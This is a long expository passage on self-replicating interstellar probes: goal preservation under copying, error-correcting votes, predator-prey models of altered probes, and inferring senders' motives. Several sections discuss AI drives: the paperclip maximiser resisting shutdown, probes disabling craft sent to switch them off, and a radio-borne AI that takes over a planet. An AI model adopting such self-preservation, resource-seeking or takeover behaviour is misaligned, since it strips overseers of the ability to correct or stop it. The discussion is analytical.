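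Something similar happened to the Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, who kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered. He thought the leaflets announcing the surrender were enemy tricks, and gave up only when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of his duties. His goal had come from the Japanese army, and he obeyed a genuine order when he received one. Yet nobody would say that Japan was still at war in the Philippines in 1973, or that it occupied the part of the island where he was hiding.

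## Whether goals survive copying and distance

A probe 50,000 light years from home is thousands of generations of copying removed from the first one. In the story of the abandoned survey, none of that copying altered the probe's goal. Benford and the Nadjs would have thought this assumption optimistic, because they expected copying errors to change what the machines did. Wiley and Ellery expected engineers to prevent this. They disagree partly about the chance that any one copying goes wrong, and a short calculation shows how small that chance has to be for the goal to survive.

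### How errors add up

Let e be the chance that copying a probe changes the new probe's goal. If every copying carries the same risk, the chance that a line of descent goes through g copyings without such a change is (1 − e)ᵍ. This is also the share of lines we should expect to find intact after g generations, provided that altered probes copy themselves at the same rate as the others.

With hops of ten light years, crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations. If e is 1 in a million, about 99 per cent of the lines reach the far side with the original goal. If e is 1 in 10,000, about 37 per cent do, and if it is 1 in 1,000, about one line in 22,000 does. Generally, the goal survives if e is much smaller than one divided by the number of generations, and is lost almost everywhere if e is much larger.

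The figure of 99 per cent describes a single line of descent. Wiley's estimate for the whole galaxy was 100 billion copyings. At an error rate of 1 in a million, about 100,000 of those would produce a newly altered machine, and these machines would pass the error on to their copies. If the sender lives near one edge of the galaxy, a typical probe is about 5,000 generations from home, and roughly half a per cent of all the probes, or 500 million, would have an altered goal.

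Whether this is acceptable depends on what the sender wants and fears. A sender who wants a survey of the galaxy can tolerate half a per cent of the maps being wrong or missing, but one who fears the runaway that Sagan and Newman described can't accept 100,000 chances for it to start.

Nobody knows what e would be for a real probe, but it depends on how likely copying errors are and how many of them change the goal. Suppose the goal takes a billion bits to write down, and each bit has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being wrong in the new probe. The chance of at least one wrong bit is then about one in a million. Most wrong bits would do nothing or would stop the program from working. Only the few that leave a working probe with a different aim count towards e. In von Neumann's design, these would mostly be in the part of the instruction that describes the extra object F.

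### Voting, and what defeats it

Engineers can make e much smaller by storing the goal more than once. Suppose each probe carries three copies and follows the version that at least two of them share. If one copy goes wrong, the probe still follows the other two and can use them to repair it. The goal is in danger only if two copies go wrong in the same generation. If each copy has a 1 in a million chance of error, the chance that a particular pair fails together is 1 in a trillion. There are three possible pairs, so the total chance is about 3 in a trillion.

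Over 100 billion copyings, we should then expect 0.3 altered machines, which means about a one in four chance that even one such error occurs anywhere in the galaxy. This slightly overstates the risk, because two damaged copies win the vote only if they contain the same mistake. If all three copies disagree, the probe can detect the error and halt the copying.

More protection takes little extra effort. If the probe compares and repairs its three copies ten times in each generation, damage has a tenth as long to build up between repairs, and the total risk falls to a tenth. With five copies, which a sender able to build a starship can presumably provide, three have to fail together, and the expected number of altered machines in the galaxy falls to about 0.000001.

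These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A burst of radiation might damage all three at once. A fault in the circuit that compares them could install the same wrong goal in all of them. A stranger who captured the probe could rewrite every copy, and so could the probe itself if it had access to them. Voting would also preserve any mistake the engineers made before launch.

Even rare shared causes of error can matter. Suppose only one error in a thousand affects all three copies. The chance of a changed goal is then about 1 in a billion per copying instead of 3 in a trillion, and we should expect around 100 newly altered machines across the galaxy instead of 0.3. A fourth or fifth copy would hardly help, because the same event would damage those too. Engineers would do better to keep the copies in different parts of the craft and write them in different codes. At this level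 of reliability, anticipating everything that could damage all the copies at once matters more than the quality of the copying.

### Machines that wear out

Kowald thinks the probes would fail even if their instructions survived perfectly. He starts from ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. A slightly faulty ribosome may therefore build slightly worse ribosomes, which may build worse ones still. Biologists who modelled this in the 1960s and 1970s found that the error rate stabilises if accuracy stays above a threshold, as it does in living cells. Below that threshold, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all, which they called an error catastrophe.

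A probe's factory has a similar problem, because its drills and welders have to make the next factory's drills and welders. In Kowald's model, which he calls a toy, each copy has 5 per cent less working quality than the probe that built it. After 45 generations, quality has dropped to 10 per cent, and the probes can no longer copy themselves. Worse probes also take longer to copy themselves. The first copy takes 500 years, and by his formula the fortieth takes about 15,000.

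He assumes that the stars are five light years apart and that the probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take another 114,000, and the expansion never gets beyond 225 light years. Probes that didn't deteriorate would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent, which Kowald chose for illustration. If each copying reduced the probe's quality by 0.01 per cent, a line would last about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy at five light years a hop. He accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe altogether, as cells do, but his main argument is that nobody would want to. Makers who live for a few thousand years at most will want results soon, and greater accuracy slows the copying down because it means more rejected parts and more inspection. They will therefore choose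 a probe that copies itself quickly but slightly inaccurately and explores their own neighbourhood.

This seems plausible for some senders, but Kowald claims that it holds for all of them. His first assumption is that biological life forms have finite lives, which doesn't cover the members of Dick's postbiological civilisations. Even mortals sometimes work for results they won't live to see, as some people do when they plant oaks. Kowald's limit fails as a general rule if even one civilisation prefers the better probe.

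Accuracy may not require many resources either. A machine can often make parts more accurate than its own. In the nineteenth century, engineers made very flat metal plates by scraping three of them against one another in turn, without needing a flat plate to start with. A probe that checked its work against physical standards of this kind, instead of against its worn parent, would not have to inherit the wear.

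Even if Kowald is right, he has described only a limit on how far the goals travel, because he stresses that the decay in his model occurs without a single bit of the software changing. The last probes, 200 light years out, are badly impaired but still trying to carry out the mission. In the same paper he assumes the loyalty that Benford doubted, writing that robotic probes, unlike living colonists, "will never change their minds or question their mission".

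### When the altered probes do better

The formula (1 − e)ᵍ assumes that altered probes copy themselves at the same rate as the rest. A small difference in that rate can matter more than the error rate. Suppose that one probe in 100 billion has an altered goal, and that its descendants leave 1 per cent more copies in each generation than the others. If nothing limited either group, the altered probes would equal the others in number after about 2,500 generations. If they left 1 per cent fewer copies, their share of the population would shrink towards zero.

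This gives goal drift a direction. Building a habitat for its makers at each stop takes a probe time and metal, so a probe that has lost that instruction can copy itself sooner. The same is true of a probe that no longer pauses to survey planets or report home. Anything the sender wants beyond copying uses time or resources that could go into making copies, so selection works against the parts of the goal that were the reason for launching the probe.

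An altered probe might also do better by dismantling the others. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) applies the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model populations such as foxes and rabbits, to probes at 500 stars. The prey are unaltered probes that copy themselves from local materials. The predators are altered probes that copy themselves by consuming prey, and they die out where there are none. When predators multiply, prey become scarce, so the predators die off and the prey recover.

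He placed the stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy and joined neighbours into a network along which both kinds of probe could travel. One star started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the rest started empty. Each star could support up to 20,000 prey. When conditions were the same at every star, both populations rose and fell about every 9 million years, and the swings faded until the numbers settled. When he made travel between stars very rare, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he let the growth rate of the prey vary from star to star, the numbers never quite settled.

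Large numbers of unaltered probes survived in all these runs. For a single star, his equations balance at about 1,000 of these prey and 430 predators. That is far fewer prey than the 20,000 the star could support, but they still make up about 70 per cent of the machines. If these numbers were right, most probes would still be doing what the sender asked, thousands of generations after others began preying on them.

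The numbers are illustrative, and some are odd. Forgan's prey take over a million years to double, while Freitas's factory could produce a new probe every 500 years, so the cycle lengths mean little. Forgan also assumes that predators can eat only prey, a weakness real ones might not share.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, removed this weakness. Foxes can't eat grass, but a probe that dismantles other probes could probably still mine an asteroid. The new model therefore adds a term that lets predators copy themselves from ordinary materials faster than they break down. This reverses Forgan's result. The predators no longer starve when prey are scarce, so their numbers keep rising. Eventually they destroy prey faster than the prey can copy themselves, and the prey go extinct.

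In the worked example, the two populations start at the same size. In the model's arbitrary units, the predators would grow at a rate of 0.75 without prey, and the prey would grow at 0.99 without predators. The predators, which are the altered line, still take over, even though they grow more slowly without prey. This happens even when the model includes no further conversion of prey into predators, so the alteration does not need to recur.

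Chen and colleagues treat all the probes as a single well-mixed population, but probes scattered over 100,000 light years are not well mixed. In Wiley's grid simulations, predators arose in particular places and left a "shadow" of unexplored sites beyond them. Enough separate outbreaks could completely surround the healthy probes. But a single outbreak can't catch the probes spreading away from it until they reach the edge of the galaxy, so extinction would come much later in some regions than in others.

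Chen and colleagues also advise against installing a "kill code" that disables any probe altered so much that it can no longer recognise the original kind as itself. Such a code links a probe's ability to gather materials with its ability to recognise its relatives, so one error could affect both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The population would then go through Forgan's cycles instead of growing without limit. Chen and colleagues prefer to keep the two abilities separate, so that any predators can also mine, replace the originals and keep growing exponentially, which they call "the wanted behavior".

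This advice makes sense only if the sender wants nothing except more machines. If the sender wanted a survey, or homes for its people, the takeover they recommend is the disaster that the kill code was meant to prevent. They expect takeovers to recur as new predators arise. After a few of them, the machines might keep nothing of the sender's purpose except the copying.

### Fewer generations

All these dangers grow with the number of generations, so a sender might use fewer. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose a high fan-out, which means launching an enormous number of probes from one place, each straight to its own destination, instead of the usual short hops from star to star. They point out that once a probe is coasting, a more distant target mainly adds travel time and a greater risk of hitting dust.

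Their scheme begins by taking Mercury apart, which they calculate would take 31 years if the machines used power from their first solar collectors to build more. The finished swarm of collectors around the Sun would power electromagnetic launchers. If each probe carried a copying machine weighing only 30 grams, at most six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy they could reach. A machine that arrived in another galaxy would build its own swarm and send probes to all the stars there almost at once. Probes would therefore reach nearly every star within two or three generations of copying.

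After three copyings, 99.97 per cent of lines are intact at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and 97 per cent at 1 in 100. A galaxy of 100 billion stars still needs about 100 billion copyings, so an error rate of 1 in a million produces about 100,000 errors. But nearly all of them occur in probes that make no further copies, so the number of altered probes stays near 100,000 instead of growing to the 500 million that short hops would give.

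But a high fan-out makes the early copyings far more important. If the single machine responsible for filling a galaxy has the wrong goal, every probe it sends out will have that goal too. Because this is again a shared cause, comparing the daughters later would not reveal it. However, there are few such machines to check. Armstrong and Sandberg would send between 2 and 40 probes to each galaxy in case some hit dust on the way, and if several arrived, they could compare their instructions before any of them started to build.

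Armstrong and Sandberg use the small number of generations to answer Robin Hanson, an economist who argued that colonists would drift towards expanding as fast as possible and leaving nothing useful behind. In Hanson's model, the fastest-moving colonists always start the next colonies, so their habits come to dominate over many short jumps. With at most two steps between the original culture and its furthest colony, selection has almost no opportunity to change the colonists' habits. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore think it more reasonable to suppose that a civilisation could keep the same motives across all its colonies.

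That is a good answer for the journey, but expansion also means settling, and settled machines have to be replaced. If a machine lasts 1,000 years, holding a star system for 10 million years takes 10,000 rounds of replacement, as many as crossing the galaxy in short hops. Across 100 billion stars, that is 10¹⁵ copyings. Three-way voting, with an error rate of 3 in a trillion, would let through about 3,000 errors. Five-way voting would reduce the expected number to 0.01, if the errors were independent. A high fan-out wouldn't help here, because it saves generations only while the probes are spreading. The selection that worried Hanson could also return once the machines had settled and begun to compete for what was left.

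### What error correction leaves alone

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a more general case that goals could last, writing about the long-term future of intelligent life rather than probes specifically. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed statements of many different values perfectly into the far future, since digital error correction can repair damage to them. They argue that it would also be technically feasible to build institutions of AGIs that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

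The arithmetic of voting supports the first claim. If a small probe can keep a file intact through 10,000 rounds of copying, an institution with many scattered archives should be able to do so easily. The second claim requires more than an intact file, because a system has to interpret a statement of values before it can pursue them.

People have preserved texts very accurately without agreeing on what they mean. Medieval Jewish scribes counted the letters, words and verses of the Hebrew Bible, which worked much like a checksum. An Isaiah scroll found near the Dead Sea in 1947 is more than a thousand years older than their manuscripts, but differs from them mostly in spelling and small details. Yet Jews and Christians have disagreed for almost two thousand years about who the suffering servant in Isaiah is.

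A probe could face the same difficulty even without a rival religion. Suppose its sender told it never to mine a world that has life. It finds a moon with a film of chemicals that grows and repairs itself but doesn't reproduce. After studying the film for a century, the probe concludes that it isn't alive and starts digging. Another probe finds a similar moon and decides to leave it alone. Both have exactly the same instruction, and their checksums match. At least one of them has misapplied the instruction, but the sender might have needed a long debate to decide which.

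A probe can learn without its goals drifting. One that discovers a better way to find molybdenum is still pursuing the same goal, and one that works out what its sender meant by "life" has become more faithful to its instructions. But error correction can't distinguish these probes from one that has persuaded itself to adopt a new goal, because it checks only whether the stored instructions have changed, and in all three cases the change is in the mind that reads them.

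Change of this kind doesn't follow (1 − e)ᵍ either. It depends on how long a probe has been thinking and what it has come across, and hardly at all on how often it has copied itself. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's machines could be only two generations from home and still have had 10 million years to reconsider. Such changes also aren't independent. If a thousand identical minds meet the same puzzle, they may well reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. Three copies of a mind that has changed its view would all vote for the new view.

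How much a sender could do about this depends partly on how the probe stores its goal. If the goal is stored in a separate file, the machine can learn without changing it, and the remaining problem is how the machine interprets the file. If the goal is instead spread through everything the machine has learned, as ours seem to be, the sender could keep it fixed only by preventing the machine from learning or by periodically restoring the machine to its state at launch.

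Restoring the machine would work, but a probe that went back to its original state every thousand years would lose a thousand years of experience each time, including whatever had persuaded it to change. It could keep its notes, but it might then read them and be persuaded again. A gentler method is for each probe to carry a dormant copy of the original mind, wake it occasionally, and ask whether it approves of what the probe is doing. The copy would have to judge from the probe's account alone, since it would know nothing else about the moon or its chemistry.

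The risk of drift through learning comes with the intelligence that Tipler and Wiley wanted their probes to have. A simple scout that photographs planets has little to reinterpret, and it might do the same thing for a billion years.

### Settlers who decide for themselves

Machines don't have to be perfect to keep the founders' aims better than people would. Landis (1993), in *The Fermi paradox*, assumed that living settlers would hardly keep them at all. In this model, settlers can found a new colony directly only within a maximum distance, so they spread from neighbour to neighbour. Messages take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. It then either becomes a colonising civilisation, with probability P, or stays where it is, with probability 1 − P.

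Whether the settlers fill the galaxy depends on P and on how many neighbours each colony has. Physicists call this a percolation problem, because the same mathematics describes water seeping through rock with some of its pores blocked. Below a critical value of P, expansion always stops after a finite number of colonies, when the outermost ones have all chosen to stay at home. Above the critical value, expansion continues indefinitely but leaves small empty regions enclosed by colonies that chose not to expand. Near the critical value, there are both very large settled regions and very large empty ones.

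In the fuller version of the model that Wiley describes, Landis took P to be one in three and gave each colony about five neighbours. If we regard expansion as the founders' aim, each new colony then has a two in three chance of dropping it. The chance that a particular chain of ten colonies all keep it is about 1 in 59,000. Probes with an error rate of 1 in a million per hop would still have a 99 per cent chance of keeping it after 10,000 hops. Landis's settlers spread as far as they do only because each colonising colony can try several neighbours, so the expansion doesn't depend on any one chain.

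The one in three is a guess, and we have no interstellar colonies to check it against. Wiley objects to a different assumption in the model, that each colony decides once and never reconsiders. He gave every colony a 1 per cent chance of reversing its decision at each step of the simulation. Colonies on the outer wall eventually sent out ships, and given enough time the settlers reached every site. Expansion also resumed when he let colonies die, because this left gaps in the wall that others could pass through.

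Wiley's change allows the settlers to fill the galaxy without preserving anything the founders wanted. A colony that stays at home for 5,000 years and then starts to expand does so for its own reasons, not to carry out its founders' plan, much as the Vikings and the Polynesians took to the sea independently. Living settlers can easily recover a common ambition that they have lost, but they are much less likely to recover an unusual one, such as a wish to catalogue every moon.

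Settlers also have many more generations in which to lose an aim. In Hart's fastest scenario, crossing the galaxy takes 650,000 years, or about 26,000 human generations at 25 years each, and every generation would have to persuade its children to keep the aim. Machines can pass on an instruction without persuasion. They are clearly the better choice for an aim that the founders can write down exactly and that needs little interpretation, such as measuring the mass of every planet, as long as the sender has taken care over copying and selection.

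The advantage shrinks as the aim becomes harder to state. If the founders want justice or beauty, the machines need enough judgement to apply the idea to cases nobody foresaw, and they may come to understand it differently. They would then be in much the same position as colonists, although a machine can still consult an exact copy of what it used to think. Some aims suit colonists better. If the founders want their descendants to live around other stars in whatever way they choose, a colony can abandon every custom it brought and still fulfil that aim.

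Machines and settlers would also fail in different ways. An overlooked design flaw could be in all 100 billion probes and might make them all fail in the same way. Colonies would abandon the founders' ideals at different times and for different reasons, and some might never abandon them. A founder who cared only that someone still held those ideals in a million years might therefore do better to rely on a thousand colonies that disagree with each other than on one well-tested probe design.

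## What a found probe would show about its senders

Someone who finds a probe can observe its behaviour but has to infer what its senders wanted. This is difficult because many different goals lead to the same behaviour, and because the probe may differ from the ones its senders designed. The senders have the opposite problem, since they know what they want but have to predict what their machines will do thousands of generations later.

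If a probe arrives in an inhabited system and starts taking a planet apart, that is some evidence that its makers were hostile. The evidence is weaker the more often peaceful makers' probes end up doing the same thing.

### From a destructive probe to its makers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason from evidence to its cause. Each possible explanation gets a weight, which is its probability before the evidence came in multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. An explanation's new probability is its share of the total weight.

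Imagine 1,000 senders that each launch the same number of probes. A hundred of the senders are destructive, and their probes stay destructive. The other 900 are peaceful, but 1 per cent of their probes turn destructive, which is as many probes as nine senders launch. Out of every 109 destructive probes, 100 come from destructive senders, so a finder who meets one can be about 92 per cent sure that its makers were destructive.

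Suppose one in ten probes comes from hostile senders, and all of those are destructive. If d is the share of peaceful senders' probes that turn destructive, the chance that a destructive probe came from hostile senders is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9d). That is 53 per cent when d is 0.1 and 18 per cent when d is 0.5. The one in ten is invented and nobody knows d, but the finder has to guess both, and watching the probe destroy things more closely won't help with either guess.

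The probe's generation number would help in judging whether its makers were destructive. Suppose each copying has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning a peaceful probe destructive. After 100 generations, d, the chance that a peaceful civilisation's probe has turned destructive, is about 0.001, and a destructive probe almost certainly had destructive makers. After 10,000 generations, d is about 0.095, and the chance that the makers were destructive is only 54 per cent. Destructive behaviour is much weaker evidence about a sender on the far side of the galaxy than about one nearby, because the probe would have gone through more generations on the way.

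The calculation also assumes that a finder is equally likely to meet any destructive probe. Runaway machines might be much more common, since selection favours probes that have dropped their other tasks. If each runaway leaves ten times as many machines as a probe built to destroy, the chances fall sharply:

| Share of peaceful senders' probes that turn destructive | Chance of destructive makers, equal numbers | Chance of destructive makers, ten times as many machines per runaway |
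|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

A factor of ten is plausible, because a line that leaves 1 per cent more copies than another in each generation is ten times as numerous after about 230 generations, if nothing limits its growth. After 1,000 generations it is about 21,000 times as numerous, and the 92 per cent in the top row falls to about 1 in 1,900.

The first examples astronomers find of a new kind of object have often been unusual. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that about a third of the stars we can see with the naked eye are giants, although fewer than 1 per cent of all stars are, because giants are bright enough to see from far away. He argues that the first civilisation we detect will probably also be unusually "loud", and perhaps unstable or near its end. In his model, even if civilisations are loud for only a millionth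 of the time, we are likely to detect a loud one first if it is more than 10,000 times as bright as a quiet one.

Kipping's point about civilisations also applies to probes, although for probes the number of machines may matter more than their brightness. The first probe anyone finds is likely to be of the most numerous or most noticeable kind, which may not be the kind that most senders launched.

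Selection can also work the other way. If probes built as weapons seek out inhabited planets and runaways wander at random, we might be ten times as likely to meet a given weapon as a given runaway. With d at 0.1, the chance that the makers were destructive would then rise from 53 per cent to 92 per cent. But people who meet a working weapon may not live to examine it, so the destructive probes that anyone studies are more likely to be slow, damaged or dead.

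### The deadly probes hypothesis

In writing on Fermi's paradox, the deadly probes hypothesis is the idea that destructive self-copying machines already roam the galaxy. It is also called the berserker hypothesis, after the machines in Fred Saberhagen's novels. Brin, in *Xenology*, describes two ways it could have come about. A civilisation might have released the machines by accident, or, in a version he takes from Gregory Benford, a paranoid species might have sent them to prevent competitors from arising. The probes in Benford's version would fill the galaxy, listen for new radio traffic and home in on it with powerful bombs.

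Ćirković considers the same two origins possible. If the makers were malevolent, he thinks they must have been among the first technological civilisations in the galaxy. If they weren't malevolent, a random fault in one probe could have passed to its copies. In either case, the makers seem to have vanished or gone into hiding.

An engineer could write a probe's instruction to destroy radio transmitters, or a copying error could create it. Both can produce the same machine, which would destroy transmitters in either case. To tell which had happened, the finders would need to know the probe's history, and its makers wouldn't be there to explain it.

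A probe that targets radio transmitters would be better evidence of hostile design than one that consumes everything in its path. The indiscriminate probe may only have lost a restraint, which a single error could remove. But to recognise artificial radio signals, trace them to a planet and attack it, a probe needs several abilities that work together, and random errors are unlikely to produce all of them from nothing.

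Even this clue is weaker than it looks, because a peaceful probe might already have most of those abilities. Bracewell's messengers had to detect radio signals and respond to their senders. A self-copying version would also carry engines and mining equipment, which could do a lot of damage. Changing only what the probe did after it found somebody would then be enough to make it a hunter.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, conclude that most of the factors affecting the danger from extraterrestrials don't depend on hostility. Even an extinct civilisation, they argue, could have left behind AI systems that are dangerous to anyone who finds them. They add that an AI hostile to its own makers could start a wave of self-replicating probes. Those probes might do exactly what their sender wanted, but their sender would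 be the AI that had destroyed the civilisation. A finder would be wrong to blame the original inhabitants, who were the AI's first victims.

### Means that serve almost any end

A finder is most likely to see a self-copying probe mining and making copies, the behaviour that reveals least about the probe's purpose.

The reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently, among others, unless someone explicitly counteracts these drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar case. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that agents seek resources because they can use space, time, matter and energy to pursue almost any goal,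 for instance by turning them into more hardware, backups or protection.

Bostrom's best-known example is a computer with the goal of making paper clips. It would resist being turned off, because that would mean fewer paper clips, and it would try to control as much of the world's matter as possible. Someone who saw only this behaviour could easily take the computer for a conqueror, and would be very unlikely to guess that its goal was to make paper clips.

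We would learn little about a probe's senders from seeing it mine an asteroid. Suppose that 95 per cent of probes from destructive senders mine asteroids, as do 90 per cent of those from peaceful senders. If we had initially put the chance that the senders were destructive at 10 per cent, then by Bayes' rule seeing the probe mine would raise it only to 10.5 per cent. Self-defence may not be much more informative. We would be alarmed if a probe disabled a spacecraft that we had sent to switch it off, but even a peaceful survey probe would have a reason to do this, because it couldn't continue its survey once switched off.

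In *Self-Preservation and Information*, William Lane uses the same thesis to predict how extraterrestrials will behave. Lane thinks we can know nothing about their ultimate goals, but that they will share two instrumental ones, survival and resources (the dual-goals hypothesis). For an advanced civilisation, Lane argues, survival means removing any threat to its existence, especially other civilisations. It would seek information as a resource from other stars, because carrying materials home would be less efficient than producing them there.

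Lane therefore expects hidden observers. In one possible strategy, a civilisation launches 50 self-copying probes, each of which makes ten more. After three rounds of copying, there are enough probes to watch the whole disc of the galaxy, each covering everything within 100 light years. At an average of 1 per cent of the speed of light, including stops, this takes about 5 million years. Each probe sends others to study any planet that seems interesting. These secretly gather information until the planet's inhabitants become too dangerous, and then destroy the inhabitants.

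Lane describes this policy as a compromise between two groups within the civilisation, the Defenders, who care mainly about survival, and the Explorers, who mainly want knowledge. Both would choose covert probes, the Defenders so that nobody could trace the probes home, and the Explorers partly so that contact didn't spoil what they wanted to study. Someone who found a probe therefore couldn't tell from its secrecy which group had prevailed.

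On this view, a long period of harmless behaviour isn't very reassuring either. Suppose half of the destructive senders' probes act harmlessly at first, and d is 0.01. A finder who meets a harmless-looking probe should lower its estimate of the chance of a destructive sender only from 10 to about 5 per cent.

Needing survival and resources doesn't determine a civilisation's strategy. Lane thinks that no civilisation can be sure that a stronger one isn't watching. If so, destroying a planet is risky because it might attract attention, and a sender that cared only about survival might do better to leave its neighbours alone. Ultimate goals could also matter. A civilisation that valued company above everything else would still need survival and resources, but might accept more danger to talk to somebody.

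### What the probe makes besides copies

Greg Matloff's *Von Neumann probes* (2022) offers a wider range of motives. According to Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022), Matloff suggests that a civilisation might want to transcend death, reproduce its species elsewhere from biological material or uploaded minds, or build structures large enough to change the course of cosmic evolution. He has also written about spreading simple life to other worlds. The Centauri Dreams article adds curiosity as a motive, and suggests that a civilisation that had lasted for aeons would probably not care much about monuments to itself.

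All of these motives could lead a civilisation to launch machines that mine raw materials and copy themselves, so Matloff's list is compatible with instrumental convergence. The machines would differ mainly in what they made besides copies, which von Neumann called F. A probe that builds artificial wombs probably comes from someone who wanted descendants, and one that releases microbes from someone who wanted to spread life. A finder can therefore learn much more about the senders from F than from the parts that do the copying.

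F is also what selection is most likely to remove. If a finder meets a machine that only copies itself, either its sender wanted nothing else or one of the machine's ancestors lost its other functions. The second explanation seems more likely, because it is hard to see why anyone would go to such trouble to make machines that only multiply.

Leftover parts might show whether a probe is a runaway or a weapon. Whales have small pelvic bones because their ancestors walked on land, and a runaway probe might likewise carry instructions for a telescope it no longer builds, or a bay where an instrument used to go. These would be evidence that it once had another purpose, and perhaps of what that purpose was. But a weapon could have such remains too, if its makers had adapted it from a survey probe, so the finder would also want to know whether the missing parts had disappeared gradually.

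### Behaviour that would separate senders

The most informative behaviour is one that probes from one kind of sender would show much more often than probes from another. Such behaviour is especially useful if it also slows copying, because errors and selection would tend to remove it. A finder who sees it therefore has some reason to think that the sender put it there and that the instructions have survived.

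Restraint near life would be evidence about a probe's senders. Suppose a probe needs molybdenum, and the best source is a moon with microbes on it, but the probe spends more time and energy to mine a poorer moon instead. Omohundro's argument implies that a drive for resources will persist unless someone counteracts it, so someone probably designed the probe to hold back. Its restraint makes an indifferent sender less likely, and a runaway probe less likely still.

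A probe's leaving a living world alone wouldn't prove that its sender was kind. Lane's observers would also leave such a world alone while they were learning from it. It would help to know whether the probe also spared life that it had finished studying or that had nothing new to offer.

A limit on copying would show that the sender had thought about the danger of runaway copying, but not whose safety it had in mind. If half of peaceful senders install a limit and only a tenth of destructive ones do, finding a limit lowers the chance that the sender is destructive from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But a selfish sender might also install one to stop its machines from competing with it for materials.

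A message seems the most natural way to learn about motives, and it would at least suggest that somebody had wanted contact. Its content is less reliable, because a friendly probe and a dangerous one could both greet us warmly and offer gifts. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a radio message that promises advanced technology as bait and includes plans for a computer and a program to run on it. The program is an AI that takes over and uses the planet to send more copies of the message.

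We would learn more from the makers' address than from a greeting. In Lane's picture, a civilisation's location is the secret it most wants to protect, so a frightened sender would avoid revealing it. We could point telescopes at the star and look for signs of the makers. Even if we found some, a cunning sender might have given us an enemy's address in the hope that we would act against that enemy.

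### Why behaviour alone can't settle what an agent wants

All these inferences assume that the probe, or whoever designed it, is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without an assumption like this, behaviour doesn't reveal preferences at all. They were studying how an AI might learn what humans want by watching them, but their result applies to other agents too.

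Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into its preferences, R, and a planner, p, which turns those preferences into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences, because one possible planner produces π whatever the preferences are.

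A probe that destroys an inhabited planet might therefore want to destroy it and be good at doing so. It might also want to protect life but have a planner that always chooses the worst way to do it. Or it might have no preferences and a planner that produces the same behaviour anyway. More observation won't show which is true, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

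Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle doesn't rule out the protector that always gets it wrong, even though that explanation sounds contrived. Any planner and preferences that explain the behaviour can both be reversed, so that the agent wants the opposite and its planner aims at the opposite of what it wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation needs only a few extra instructions, so it is almost as simple as the original.

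One empty explanation is simpler still, namely that the agent wants to do exactly what it does and always does what it wants. This is close to the shortest explanation possible, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that a sensible account of human preferences would be longer, because it has to include many details about how people go wrong. If they are right, a strict preference for simplicity would favour the empty account.

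People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. If a man runs after a departing bus, we assume he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it and misjudged his speed. We would have much less reason to trust such assumptions about a machine from another star.

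The safest assumption is probably that engineers built the probe to work. A machine that has crossed light years and copied itself thousands of times is unlikely to fail at everything it tries, which counts against the idea that it is meant to protect but always gets it wrong. But this supports conclusions only about the original design. If a copying error has changed what the probe does, its present behaviour may not have been designed by anyone, and its competence at mining is no evidence that anyone wanted the result.

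A finder might also be able to open the probe and examine its stored instructions. These would be a different kind of evidence, since the theorem concerns behaviour alone. They might include a rule against harming life that a faulty sensor had prevented the probe from applying. The finder would still have to work out what the instructions meant, and then whether they expressed what the sender wanted. For example, a sender that asked for "a complete survey" may not have realised that the probe would dismantle planets to look inside them.

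### Promises from makers who may be gone

A finder who can't work out the probe's intentions might try to make an agreement with it. Suppose the probe promises that its makers will leave the Earth alone for a million years. Its authority to promise this depends on the instructions its makers gave it, as Hobbes held for actors and their authors. A more practical problem is that the makers may not exist, and if they do, they don't know about the promise.

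If the makers live 1,000 light years away, a message to them and their answer will take 2,000 years in total. If their probe had made this promise to the Roman emperor Tiberius in AD 26, their answer would be reaching us about now. By then they might have launched a second fleet with different orders, without meaning to break the promise.

Promises can outlive the people who make them. England and Portugal signed a treaty of alliance in 1386, and Britain invoked it in 1943 to obtain bases in the Azores. But each generation in both countries knew about the alliance and had reasons to keep it. When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, they repudiated the tsars' debts, although the creditors were close by and furious. A civilisation that had changed as much as Russia would have less to fear from us than the Bolsheviks did from their creditors.

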